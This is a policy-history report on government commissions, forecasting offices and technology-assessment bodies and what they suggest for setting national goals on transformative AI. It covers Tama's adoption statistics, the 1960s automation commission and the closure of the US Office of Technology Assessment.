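# National commissions and forecasting bodies that set goals for transformative AI

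## What these bodies are and how often governments follow them

Governments facing an unfamiliar technology often ask a body outside the ordinary ministries to do part of the thinking. Some of these bodies forecast what will happen and when, others propose goals for the country, and a few attempt both. One of their subjects is now transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability instead, as AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Many narrow systems might together transform an economy without any of them being general, and a general system might stay in a laboratory for some time before output or employment changed much. A goal for transformative AI is therefore a goal about society, and setting one takes more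 than a forecast of what AI models will be able to do.

### Five kinds of body

A body's name does not reliably show whether it is a commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a guide by the US Congress's research staff, notes that American law does not define "congressional commission", that some regulators have the word in their titles, and that some real commissions are called a "board", "panel" or "task force". Its working definition is a temporary body that Congress sets up to advise or commemorate, that has at least some members chosen by members of Congress, and that reports to Congress. By that definition, Congress has created more than 170 commissions since 1989. Presidents and departments appoint commissions too, so in the broad sense a commission is a temporary advisory body that a government or legislature appoints and that has no regulatory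 power.

A regulator is permanent and has legal authority over the people or firms in its field. The US Federal Trade Commission, despite its name, is a regulator. An interagency task force consists of officials from several departments, whom a president or prime minister brings together to coordinate work those departments already have the power to do, so it can act fast but seldom contradicts its own government. A standing council has no end date. Its members, who may be ministers, officials or outside experts, meet year after year and can draw on the council's earlier work in a way a commission can't, but they produce no single final report for the press and the legislature to react to. A forecasting office estimates what will happen, by survey, scenario or probability, and need not recommend anything. It sometimes uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's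 answers and then answer again.

Some bodies fit more than one of these categories. Five times, Congress has let a commission draw up a list of military bases to close or realign, and has bound itself to consider the list under a fast-track procedure. The president and Congress had to accept or reject the list as a whole. The commission was temporary, but unlike ordinary commissions, it had a formal power of proposal.

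### Three jobs and four questions

Forecasting what may happen, choosing what the country should want, and getting it done through law or money are separate jobs, even where one body takes on two of them. In January 2001 the US Commission on National Security/21st Century, known as Hart-Rudman after its two chairmen, forecast that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. It also set a goal by proposing a new homeland security agency. The forecast did not dictate the goal, since someone who believed it fully could have preferred to spend the money on intelligence or to change foreign policy. The government acted on neither before the attacks of September 11 that year. The political scientist Jordan Tama recounts in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) that Senator Joseph Lieberman then called the chairmen to testify and wrote a bill around their main proposal. Congress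 did the third job in November 2002, when it created the Department of Homeland Security, with some 22 organisations and 180,000 employees.

To compare bodies as different as a forecasting office and a presidential commission, it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. Was the goal specific enough to check?
2. Who, beyond its authors, accepted it?
3. Did it survive a change of government?
4. Did money or law stand behind it?

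These four questions were written for this report and are not based on a published scale. A goal such as "leadership in AI" fails the first because nobody can say on a given date whether the country has reached it, while a promise to train a stated number of engineers by a stated year passes. The second is whether there is a shared objective, meaning a national goal that several parties, branches of government or sectors accept as their own. The third matters more for transformative AI than for a base closure, because the change could stretch over several electoral terms. The fourth matters because a goal with neither a budget line nor a statute depends on the goodwill of whoever holds office. The questions don't cover whether a goal is a good one, so a foolish goal could pass all four.

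### Tama's count

The best evidence on how often governments do what commissions recommend is Tama's study of American national security commissions. It covers all 55 that Congress or the executive branch created between 1981 and 2009. *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff 2019), a memo written to brief the US commission on AI at the start of its work, gives the results. Tama distinguished crisis commissions, which follow a disaster or scandal, from agenda commissions, which are created without one to advance a policy on some complex matter. For each commission, he took the recommendations that received the most attention in its report and checked whether the US government had adopted each one fully, partly or not at all in the two years after the report came out.

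| Outcome within two years | Agenda commissions | Crisis commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Government adopted the recommendation fully | 31% | 56% |
| Government adopted it in part | 17% | 15% |
| Government did not adopt it | 52% | 29% |

At these rates, if an agenda commission makes 20 key recommendations, the government adopts about six in full and three or four in part, and does not act on about ten. For a crisis commission with the same 20, it would adopt about eleven in full and three in part, and would not act on about six. The partial share is similar for both types, so nearly all of the crisis commissions' advantage is in full adoption. Tama and Kirchhoff told the AI commission that "a betting political scientist" would expect some government action on about half of its proposals. They added that results varied widely: some agenda commissions changed nothing of note, and the best matched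 the important crisis commissions.

An older count covering a broader set of subjects gave a similar result. Tama's 2011 book *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, which grew out of an earlier version of this dataset, cites Thomas Wolanin's 1975 study of 99 commissions. Wolanin found that the executive branch or Congress acted on at least one important recommendation from about half of them, though that standard is much lower than Tama's.

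### What the adoption rate leaves out

A government can adopt a commission's proposal without solving the problem behind it. The 9/11 Commission, on the attacks of 2001, proposed a director of national intelligence to oversee the separate spy agencies, and Congress created the post in 2004. In a set of reviews of Tama's book (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*), Loch Johnson, who had worked on an earlier intelligence commission, complains that Congress also stripped the post of meaningful authority over budgets and staff. Another reviewer, Glenn Hastedt, mentions that a privacy and civil liberties board that came out of the same commission's proposals had been "virtually invisible" under two presidents. Tama replies that a commission should not answer for what happens next, because it has usually disbanded before anyone carries out its ideas. That is fair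 to commissions, but a 48% adoption rate is still weak evidence of how much of the original problem anyone solved.

The two-year window has odd effects too. The homeland security department arrived 22 months after Hart-Rudman reported, just inside the limit, and only because terrorists attacked in the meantime. Had the attack come three years later, the same proposal would have gone down as a failure. The Iraq Study Group of 2006 shows the opposite error. President George W. Bush rejected its main proposals, and Barack Obama, then a senator, built his plan for ending the war on them and followed it as president from 2009, after the window had closed. (Hastedt thinks Tama overreaches in crediting the group with that.)

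A high rate also does not necessarily mean that the commission caused anything. According to Tama, other officials or experts had already proposed most of what commissions recommend, and the idea of a single intelligence director goes back at least to 1971. Sometimes there is good evidence that a commission did cause a change. Officials told Tama in interviews that the report of the commission on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had led the president to overrule the FBI and parts of the Justice Department on reorganisation. One said of the changes, "They wouldn't have happened but for the commission". Few recommendations in the count are supported by similar testimony.

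The count depends on visible decisions, so Tama also asked participants and officials to rate each commission's influence from one to five. The median rating was 2.95, and the 9/11 Commission scored highest at 4.61. Johnson doubted the ratings. The commission he had served scored 2.78, although he could list quiet changes it had prompted inside the agencies. A terrorism commission scored 3.08 even though the government had ignored its main recommendations for a year and a half. Some ratings rested on as few as two interviews, and the median was six. The two measures have different weaknesses, but crisis commissions score higher on both.

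The rate also gives every key recommendation the same weight regardless of difficulty, so a new reporting line between two offices counts as much as a new department. Governments presumably adopt cheap and uncontroversial proposals more readily, and a commission could raise its score by asking for little. Tama did not test this directly, but he found that commissions with narrow mandates prompt more reform than those with broad ones. He attributed this to the ease of reaching unanimity on a small subject, though it may simply be that small requests are easier to grant. A commission on transformative AI would have a very broad mandate.

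Finally, the sample covers only American national security commissions and ends in 2009. Tama expects crises to create opportunities for commissions on domestic subjects and in other countries too, but he presents this as an expectation. He also suggests that domestic goals may be harder to achieve, because reorganising an intelligence agency does not affect most people's income, whereas the spending cuts and tax increases that a presidential fiscal commission proposed in 2010 were bound to provoke passionate opposition. AI policy that affects employment looks more like the fiscal case.

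### Where a commission's influence comes from

A body that cannot pass laws or fund its proposals has to persuade those who can. Tama and Kirchhoff attribute its influence to expertise and political credibility, and add that successful commissions build coalitions while they work. Expertise matters most where no other part of government has the same knowledge. Credibility comes from members who are independent, well regarded and from different parties.

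Tama's theory explains how a commission's credibility can lead to reform. After a disaster, many officials agree that something must change but disagree about what, and each agency protects its own interests. A unanimous bipartisan report gives them one proposal to unite behind, which bargaining theory calls a "focal point". Legislators can back it without seeming to surrender to the other side. On this account, originality matters little, because the commission's contribution is to make an old idea safe to support.

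Over two-thirds of the panels Tama studied reported without dissent. A member of a congressional committee gains publicity by dissenting, whereas most commissioners have no other platform and know that a split report will have less influence. The 2010 fiscal commission had 18 commissioners, 12 of them sitting members of Congress, and only 11 endorsed the final plan.

Tama and Christopher Kirchhoff, who wrote the memo together, had earlier disagreed about where a commission's credibility comes from. Tama's book attributes it to independence, stature and bipartisanship, and argues that technical knowledge is seldom what makes a commission appealing. Kirchhoff's doctoral thesis, *Fixing the national security state* (2010), which followed the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the Iraq Study Group, argues that members' stature does not confer credibility at the outset. It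 argues that commissions earn credibility by finding and publishing the state's errors through their investigations, which requires an aggressive professional staff. A commission on transformative AI would deal largely with events that have not happened, so it would have less to uncover than an accident inquiry, which has wreckage, documents and witnesses. It would therefore have to rely more on its members' standing or the quality of its analysis.

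The public may notice little of this. Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, ran four survey experiments in which people judged either a president who acted directly or one who handed the issue to a commission. Approval did not differ significantly, and neither did people's view of how effective the resulting policy would be. This weakens the idea that a commission gives its proposals authority with voters. Tama's mechanism could still hold, since it works mainly on legislators and officials who need political cover, but these results give little reason to think a commission can rely on public prestige to advance its goals.

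Building a coalition is the part most within a commission's control. Harold Brown, who led the intelligence commission on which Johnson served, told Tama that getting anything through Congress takes an all-out effort with plenty of media exposure, and that his own panel had not made that effort. The 9/11 commissioners used private money to keep lobbying for their proposals long after the commission had closed. Tama also thinks every successful proposal needs a champion inside government, though that person may appear late, as Lieberman did.

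Governments follow commissions created by the executive branch more often than those created by Congress, which takes longer to name members and tends to choose a more divided group. The main exception is the 9/11 Commission, a congressional body with a broad mandate, which Tama takes as proof that a commission's origin does not determine its outcome.

### Why presidents appoint them anyway

Even if half of an agenda commission's main proposals go nowhere, politicians have other reasons to create one. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who analysed every presidential commission over a 20-year span, said in KPBS's radio report *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions* (2010) that commissions are "almost worthless in terms of policy impact" but have great political value. A president has more problems than time, and a commission is a respectable way to postpone one. Presidents also create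 commissions, she said, when the existing bureaucracy cannot solve a problem. As a candidate in 2008, Obama mocked commissions as Washington's way of promising to get back to you later, but he had created several by the middle of 2010.

Zegart's low estimate of the commissions' impact and Tama's higher one conflict less than they seem to. Zegart studied intelligence commissions in the decade before September 2001, when no great crisis pushed reform along, and Tama also found that agenda commissions did poorly. The two studies also used different measures. Zegart asked whether agencies had implemented a recommendation, while Tama asked only whether the government had adopted it.

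Critics whom the Congressional Research Service summarises accuse legislators of using commissions for "blame avoidance", claiming credit for a popular report and letting the commission take the blame for an unpopular one. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, finds that governments there also used commissions this way, but held back when giving authority to experts looked riskier than keeping it. Tama's later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* (2014), argues that presidents may also want commissions as leverage over their own departments, because the reforms commissions inspire often centralise policy making.

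Commissions appointed for cynical reasons can still lead to reform. Bush appointed the commission on Iraqi weapons largely to relieve pressure in an election year, and it led to the reorganisation of part of the FBI. Tama concludes that commissions formed to deflect pressure tend to bring about more reform than those formed to influence policy, because the pressure makes reform possible. Presidents also can't be sure what a commission will report. Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission on civil disorders after the Detroit riots of 1967, and its report embarrassed him by blaming white society for the ghetto and implying that his social programmes were not working. The report sold more than two million copies, but no significant change in policy followed.

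## American commissions on national goals and automation, 1960 to 1970

Between 1960 and 1970 three bodies, none created in response to a disaster, advised American presidents on what the country should want or expect over the coming decade. Dwight Eisenhower asked a panel of eminent citizens to propose national goals, Congress created a commission on automation and jobs under Lyndon Johnson, and Richard Nixon set up a small White House staff to project social trends.

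### Eisenhower's Commission on National Goals

In his State of the Union message of January 1959, Eisenhower called for guides reaching five or even ten years ahead. By that summer, the magazine *This Week* was printing the national goals chosen by 45,000 Americans. In February 1960 Eisenhower named Henry Wriston, president of the American Assembly, as chairman of a commission to set goals for the nation. In his *Memorandum Concerning the Commission on National Goals*, Eisenhower (1960) asked the members to identify the great issues of their generation and describe the country's objectives on each. He wanted to know how the economy could meet the Communist challenge, and how to improve people's health and well-being without centralising too much authority.

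The commission was not an official body, and private sources paid for it through the American Assembly, a non-partisan educational organisation that Eisenhower had founded at Columbia University in 1950. Its eleven members included the heads of General Dynamics and DuPont, a retired federal judge, the president of the University of California, a former president of Harvard, and George Meany, who led the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation. According to *U.S. President's Commission on National Goals* (Lewis, 1966), an inventory of the commission's papers, the members chose fifteen topics and a writer for each, with a panel to advise and criticise. They then commented on the drafts and approved or rejected them. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, wrote on technological change.

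The published book, *Goals for Americans*, listed eleven goals at home and four abroad. The domestic goals included "Equality", "Economic Growth", "Technological Change" and "Living Conditions", and the foreign ones included "Disarmament" and "Helping to Build an Open and Peaceful World". Few Americans would have opposed any of these, but the members disagreed on some of the details. Meany commented on the outline and the draft report, and wrote letters about the chapter on economic growth. Besides the commission's report, the book's proofs contain "additional statements", presumably members' reservations.

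Eisenhower wrote in *Letter to Dr. Henry Wriston on His Acceptance of the Chairmanship* (1960) that he hoped to see the report before he left office. It reached him on November 16, 1960, eight days after John F. Kennedy won the election to succeed him. The staff stayed until about May 1961 to promote it. They arranged newspaper condensations, discussion groups and a four-day assembly in Wisconsin, and the Advertising Council ran advertisements for the goals in national magazines. The staff's clippings fill several boxes and include editorials, broadcasters' comments and some foreign coverage.

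The new administration had no part in choosing the goals and no duty to pursue them. In *Commission on Goals for 1976* (1969), a White House memorandum proposing a new attempt, Nixon's adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan called the earlier exercise a "precious precedent" but named no policy that had come of it. He criticized it for appearing in the last months of the administration that commissioned it and for having neither a timetable nor firm costs. The National Planning Association, a private research group, later calculated what the goals would cost and, Moynihan reported, found them quite impossible to meet.

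### From the 1955 hearings to the automation commission

Congress worried about automation for years before it created a commission on the subject. In October 1955 Representative Wright Patman of Texas held nine days of hearings on automation and technological change, where witnesses described electronic computers that processed insurance claims and machines that needed little supervision. Frazier (2025) thinks the resulting report is a good model for AI policy and summarises its eleven recommendations in *Lessons From 1955*. The first was to keep the economy growing so that displaced workers could find other jobs. Others called for retraining, better labour statistics and local programmes. Patman's subcommittee also thought that companies that automated should carry the human costs of displacement and that unions should not blindly defend the status quo.

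The economy was booming in 1955, and the recommendation to keep it that way demanded no sacrifice. Unemployment then rose gradually, settling at a higher level after each recession. The historian McGee writes in *Confronting Automation* that an "automation panic" had gripped the press and the public by the mid-1960s. Interest groups demanded that the government act but disagreed about what it should do, and the Johnson administration turned to economists for an authoritative answer.

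The senators who wanted a commission disagreed about its purpose too. Their rival bills appear in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a hearing that July. Jacob Javits and his co-sponsors wanted a commission to forecast which workers would lose their jobs over the next ten years and to say who should bear the cost. It would have five seats for business, five for unions and six for the general public. Philip Hart's first bill proposed a commission to find unmet needs in American communities and direct new technology towards them. Its seats would go to members of Congress, federal agencies and nominees of the National Academy of Sciences. Joseph Clark, who chaired the hearing, had put his name to both bills.

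In a law that Johnson signed on August 19, 1964, Congress told the new commission both to forecast job losses over ten years and to identify communities' unmet needs. The commission had about a year. Johnson appointed its fourteen members that December, including three union presidents (the best known was Walter Reuther of the car workers), several business leaders, and the civil rights leader Whitney Young. Howard Bowen, an economist and university president, chaired the commission, and the academics included the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell. When one businessman died in 1965, Watson of IBM replaced him, and then dissociated himself from every recommendation involving computers because his company made them.

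### The forecast of 88.7 million jobs

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress published its findings in *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. It rejected both complacency and the view that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. It measured the pace of technical change by output per man-hour, the amount an average worker produces in an hour. In the private economy, this had grown by 2% a year before the Second World War and by 3.2% a year since 1947. Without agriculture, the post-war figure was only 2.5%. The commission concluded that change had sped up but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely in the next ten years.

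The members argued that, to keep unemployment from rising, output must grow as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, minus the rate at which working hours fall. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4% a year and unemployment rose. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. The members expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9% a year over the following five years. If productivity across the whole economy, government included, rose at its post-war trend of 2.8% a year and hours fell by 0.3 to 0.4%, output would need to grow by about 4.3 or 4.4% a year to keep unemployment level. If it grew more slowly, the members wrote, public policy would be at fault and not technology.

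The commission took its jobs forecast from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projected that 88.7 million people would be working in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. Farms would lose about a million jobs. Manufacturing employment would grow 14% and government employment 54%, mostly in states and cities, while the number of unskilled labourers would hardly change. These figures depended heavily on the assumption that unemployment would be 3% in 1975. The bureau was calculating where people would work if the government kept demand high, so the projection could not show whether automation would cause mass unemployment.

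The forecast included a warning that if black and other non-white workers held the same share of each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. Even if they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would be about two and a half times the national rate.

By 1970 the evidence supported the commission's main point. Nixon (1970) wrote in *Annual Message to the Congress* that unemployment had averaged 5.5% in the first half of the 1960s and that the second half had brought relatively full employment. Computers had continued to spread during this time. But prices rose sharply in the second half of the decade, and some of the demand came from the Vietnam War, so those years do not show that a government could have produced full employment in peacetime without inflation. The target year, 1975, was a recession year with unemployment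 far above the 3% the projection had assumed, but this does not prove anything about automation's effect on employment.

A long and rather sarcastic review in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 had anticipated the trouble with prices. The reviewer complained that the commission never asked how to keep higher government spending from raising wages and prices. This was a little unfair, since the members did discuss inflation and wanted to relieve it by training the unemployed for jobs that employers could not fill, though they had no answer if training was not enough.

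The reviewer also objected to the method, using horses as an analogy. The American horse population had grown until 1910, when it reached about 20 million, and horses were eating better and working fewer hours. A horse commission meeting in 1907, when cars were already in use but tractors were not, would have projected the trend forward and recommended more public spending to keep horses employed, but no amount of spending could have saved their jobs. He argued that human workers might one day be in the same position, once machines could do enough tasks better and more cheaply. The question would then be how to divide income between wage earners and the owners of machines.

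The commission had a partial defence in studies it had ordered, which showed that an important invention took about 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use and perhaps five more to matter to the economy. Any invention that would matter by 1975 ought therefore to have been visible already. Congress had asked only about the next decade, and the members' reasoning held up over that period. But it did not account for an invention like the tractor arriving in the second decade, or for a technology that spread much faster than the ones they had studied.

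### Jobs and income

The members wanted unemployment at 3.5% or lower by the beginning of 1967. They proposed that the federal government become the employer of last resort for people still out of work. It would initially spend about $2 billion on 500,000 full-time jobs in hospitals, schools, parks and other public services, and the number of jobs would grow each year for five years. The members estimated that such services could use 5.3 million people with relatively low skills.

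They also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which would pay families below a set income through the tax system. Welfare at the time usually reduced a family's payment by a dollar for each dollar it earned, in effect a 100% tax on working. A negative income tax would reduce the payment by less than the family earned. Estimates of the cost ran from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on how high Congress set the income floor. Their other recommendations included fourteen years of free schooling, a national computer system to match workers with vacancies, and the transfer of the state-run employment offices to the federal government.

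Little of the commission's income and jobs programme became law as proposed. Congress never enacted a general negative income tax. Nixon proposed an income floor for families with children in 1969, and the House passed it but the Senate did not. Congress did fund public service jobs in 1971, when unemployment had risen again, but for two years instead of the five the commission had proposed.

Unemployment fell from about 5.0% in the month that Johnson signed the law creating the commission to 3.8% when the members reported, according to figures on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The members insisted that the issues were as urgent as before, but the worry that had persuaded Congress to act was fading.

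The commission's sponsors had also brought different aims to it, which showed in the responses to its concrete proposals. The three union presidents, with Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, signed the report but regretted that it lacked urgency. Philip Sporn of the American Electric Power Company and Patrick Haggerty thought it dwelt too much on the problems that technology caused and too little on what it had achieved. The only printed comments on the jobs and income chapter came from the union presidents and their allies, who wanted federal minimum standards for welfare payments and wanted civilian needs met despite the cost of Vietnam. The negative income tax may have drawn no printed objection from business members because the commission asked only for "serious study" of it. The members did differ openly over who should decide the country's priorities from then on.

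### The objection to official goals

In its report, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress suggested a permanent successor, a national body of private citizens from different interests. The body would follow social change, forecast trends, and discuss national goals and the options for reaching them. The commission's members did not endorse a particular format for it.

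Sporn objected in a footnote. He accepted temporary commissions with limited purposes, but he called a single official agency that studied national goals and judged the nation's performance "the denial of the essence of a free society". Businesses, unions, universities, Congress and the executive branch already argued continually about what the country should do. He thought that handing that job to a select few would reduce the public's part in it, even though the members said they wanted to enlarge that part.

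The other members replied in the main text that the body they proposed would show which alternatives were possible and what each would cost, but would not plan the future. The president and Congress would still decide. The members also argued that the body would protect freedom. Forecasts were becoming necessary for policy, and if only the government made them, officials could bias or suppress the inconvenient ones. A body of private citizens would be a check on that.

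The union presidents, joined by Bell and Young, wanted to go further. They asked for national economic planning of the kind then practised in Western Europe, where government, business and labour agreed on common forecasts and priorities and each then made its own plans. They wrote that such planning "involves no compulsion".

Wriston's commission had faced the same complaint six years earlier. In a broadcast held by Indiana University Libraries, Wriston and a fellow member, the newspaper editor Erwin Canham, said that Americans set their own goals and that the commission did not mean to impose its conclusions. They called the report a handbook to help citizens think, with suggestions drawn from current public opinion.

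That answer suits a temporary, privately funded panel better than the permanent body Sporn had in mind. His case rested on the influence that one official list of priorities might gain over everybody else's, rather than on compulsion, and a promise not to coerce does not remove that influence. He said less about how the many groups he trusted would get forecasts that did not come from the government or an interested party. The dispute is partly about permanence, and no American goals body of the decade lasted long enough to test either view.

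### Nixon's National Goals Research Staff

In his memorandum of April 1, 1969, Moynihan tried to correct the earlier faults. He proposed a commission that would set goals for 1976, the bicentenary of American independence and, he hoped, the last year of Nixon's presidency. This time, the administration setting the goals would also have to reach them. He wrote that it was not enough for a report to reflect "the feelings of distinguished men". Every goal would have a price, and analysts would check whether progress on one made another harder, since many goals were incompatible. One of his examples was infant mortality, on which the United States was falling further behind other rich countries. He wanted the commission to hold meetings across the country, and he thought its work could lead to a permanent forecasting office attached to the president.

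Nixon appointed a staff of experts but no commission. According to *FG 6-13 National Goals Research Staff*, the Nixon Library's guide to the staff's files, the White House announced "a small, highly technical staff" that July to collect data on social needs and project social trends. Leonard Garment, a presidential consultant, directed the staff, which kept in touch with Moynihan and with Arthur Burns, another of Nixon's counsellors. Nixon got a forecasting office at once, but without the business leaders, unionists or public meetings that might have committed anyone outside the White House to its conclusions.

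The National Goals Research Staff issued its only report, the 228-page *Toward balanced growth, quantity with quality*, on July 4, 1970, the date Moynihan had suggested for his commission. In the introduction, quoted in the National Academy of Public Administration's *Reflections on Federal Foresight Initiatives in the 1970s* (2016), Moynihan distinguished programmes from policy. Programmes are what a government puts into society, such as a grant or a training scheme, while policy concerns the results, such as whether fewer infants die. On that view, a government that wants goals has to measure results.

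The staff produced no second report. The library's files on it thin out after 1970, and the last folder, labelled for 1973 onwards, is empty. The most likely explanation is that the staff depended on a few patrons and, because no law had created it, could lapse when they lost interest or moved on. Burns left to chair the Federal Reserve early in 1970, and Moynihan returned to Harvard at the end of that year.

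### Assent without action

| | Commission on National Goals | Automation commission | National Goals Research Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific enough to check? | Mostly not: broad headings, no dates or firm costs | Yes in part: 3.5% unemployment by 1967, 500,000 public jobs | No: "balanced growth" sets a direction only |
| Who accepted it? | Business, union and university leaders, as individuals | All fourteen members, several with printed reservations | No outside members to commit anyone |
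| Did it survive a change of government? | Only as a precedent | Some ideas returned under Nixon in altered form | Never tested: it lapsed under Nixon |
| Did money or law stand behind it? | Private money, for writing and publicity | A law created it, but none bound Congress to its proposals | A presidential announcement |

The commissioners agreed most easily on the broadest goals because these required no one to give anything up. A union president and the head of a chemical company could both endorse "Economic Growth" without settling whether it should come from tax cuts or public spending. They would have had to argue about that only once someone estimated what the goals would cost, which the National Planning Association did after the goals commission had stopped work. The automation commission included some cost estimates in its report, which made its programme easier to judge but also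 easier to reject, and its members had to soften the most expensive proposal into a request for study.

Late delivery troubled later efforts too. According to the National Academy of Public Administration article, supporters of long-range planning tried in the 1970s to write it into law so that it would not depend on one president's interest. The article's author took part in that campaign and regrets how it ended, but the dates are clear enough. Jimmy Carter ordered a large study of world population and resources, "Global 2000", which officials finished in July 1980, in the middle of an election year. Ronald Reagan won, and his administration rejected the study and, in the spring of 1981, abolished the planning staffs in the civilian departments.

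## Advice to parliaments: the US Office of Technology Assessment and Finland's Committee for the Future

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to analyze the likely effects of technologies and set out policy options for lawmakers, without choosing among them. Reagan's administration could abolish the planning staffs in its own departments but not this office, because it worked for Congress. The office closed in 1995. In 1993, Finland's parliament set up a committee of its own members to debate the country's long-term future and say what Finland should aim for. The committee still meets.

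### An adviser that belonged to Congress

In the 1960s members of Congress complained that they had to judge large technical programmes on the word of the people who would run them. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees too often took expert advice from the scientists who would spend the money. In the 1972 House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service history of the agency, quotes both men.

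Some people doubted that technology assessment was possible. In 1970, one academic told a House subcommittee that nobody could trace the indirect effects even of past inventions, and that the market guided technology better than any official body could. Businesses feared that assessment would become "technology arrestment". The National Academy of Engineering shared that fear until it ran trial assessments with nearly 50 participants. It then told Congress that the method could be useful.

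In the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, Congress gave control of the office to a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. The office's director sat on the board without a vote, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. According to a Congressional Research Service account, the 1967 bill would have given all five board seats to members of the public. Later versions reduced the public's share, and the final Act gave the public seats only on a separate advisory council. Emilio Daddario, who wrote the first bill, later described that council as a hurried invention with an ill-defined role.

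The chair of any congressional committee could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment, either alone or for the committee's senior minority member. The office's board could also request one, as could its director after consulting the board. Staff then worked out the scope with outside contractors and advisory panels, in which organised interest groups took part. After outside experts had reviewed the draft, the office delivered a report that set out the policy options and what each would involve, and left the choice to Congress. The process often took 18 months or more. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in 2006 that this approach appealed to many members because they do not want to be told what to do, whereas the National Academies, the main American scientific advisory body, usually bring experts to a consensus on what Congress should do.

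Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment $2 million for its first year and $21.3 million for 1995 (about $33 million in 2019 prices). From 1985 Congress capped the staff at 143, though the office also relied heavily on contractors. In just over two decades it produced about 750 items, including background papers and workshop proceedings, so there were far fewer full assessments.

### What the studies changed

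In 1983 the House Committee on Government Operations asked the office how well lie detectors worked, because the Reagan administration wanted to test more federal employees. The office reviewed the published research and reported the same year. It found some support for using the tests in criminal investigations and very little for using them to screen staff or job applicants. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from screening people with lie detectors but exempted government agencies, whose tests had prompted the request. Unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned against the tests, so the study was one influence among several.

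Other claims for the office are harder to check. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025) reports that 34 representatives, in a letter asking for money to restore the office, credited it with saving more than $350 million on computers at the Social Security Administration. They also credited it with the repeal of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that subsidised alternatives to oil. But oil prices had been falling for several years when Congress closed the corporation, which weakened the case for keeping it regardless of the office's work.

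In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment published a report on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which described the weapons' effects and the trade-offs among ways of controlling them. It warned that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington in the right weather could kill up to three million people. Lawmakers cited the report at a hearing in November 2001, six years after the office closed, when someone had posted anthrax to the Senate, as The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* recounts.

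### The missile defence study

The office's most damaging controversy began in 1984, when it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary. Carter examined the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. He concluded that a near-perfect defence was so unlikely that neither public expectations nor national policy should rest on it.

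The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a critique the same year. It generally praised the office's quality controls but accused at least one division of putting the political goal of discrediting the missile shield ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the programme and from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed Carter's technical work. The office's director chose three analysts to review the paper, and they commended it and told him not to withdraw it. Heritage called those reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms said that the office had long since stopped pretending to be objective. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman who later tried to revive the office, replied many years later that the technology would not work as claimed and that the office had simply said so.

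Holt may well have been right about the physics, but that would not have settled the dispute. If an office finds that a programme can't deliver its main promise, it has in effect advised against the programme, even if it recommends nothing. Carter's conclusion about national policy was also close to a recommendation. In a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Richard Sclove argued more broadly that assessors make value judgments when they decide which effects to study, so a claim to pure objectivity is misleading.

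The evenly split board was supposed to protect the office from such accusations. But committee chairs come from the majority party, and every House chair was a Democrat from the office's founding until 1995. House Republicans could request a study only through the board or a Democratic chair. This would have made the office look partisan to them even if every report had been fair.

### Closure in 1995

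Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 and set out to cut the government, starting with Congress's own budget. The House did not appoint its members to the office's board in 1995, so the senators ran it alone. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, already did "very much the same thing". He accepted that the office had done good work but said it had outgrown its usefulness. Others complained it was too slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, later wrote that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided.

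Senator Daniel Inouye answered that the auditors were not scientists, that the research service was busy with members' daily questions, and that both would probably face cuts of their own. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half called the office very useful and nobody called it "not useful". It had admirers in both parties, and Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed a compromise: moving it into the research service, cutting 50 of its 190 jobs and reducing its budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed the merger because it thought the research service would suffer, and the final law left the merger out.

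Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment through the annual bill that funds Congress, so at the final vote, members could oppose the closure only by voting against the whole bill. Bill Clinton vetoed the bill for an unrelated reason, saying that Congress should not look after its own business before the people's, but the same text became law in November 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created the office, and the Act remains in the U.S. Code, so the office still exists in law but has no money, staff or board.

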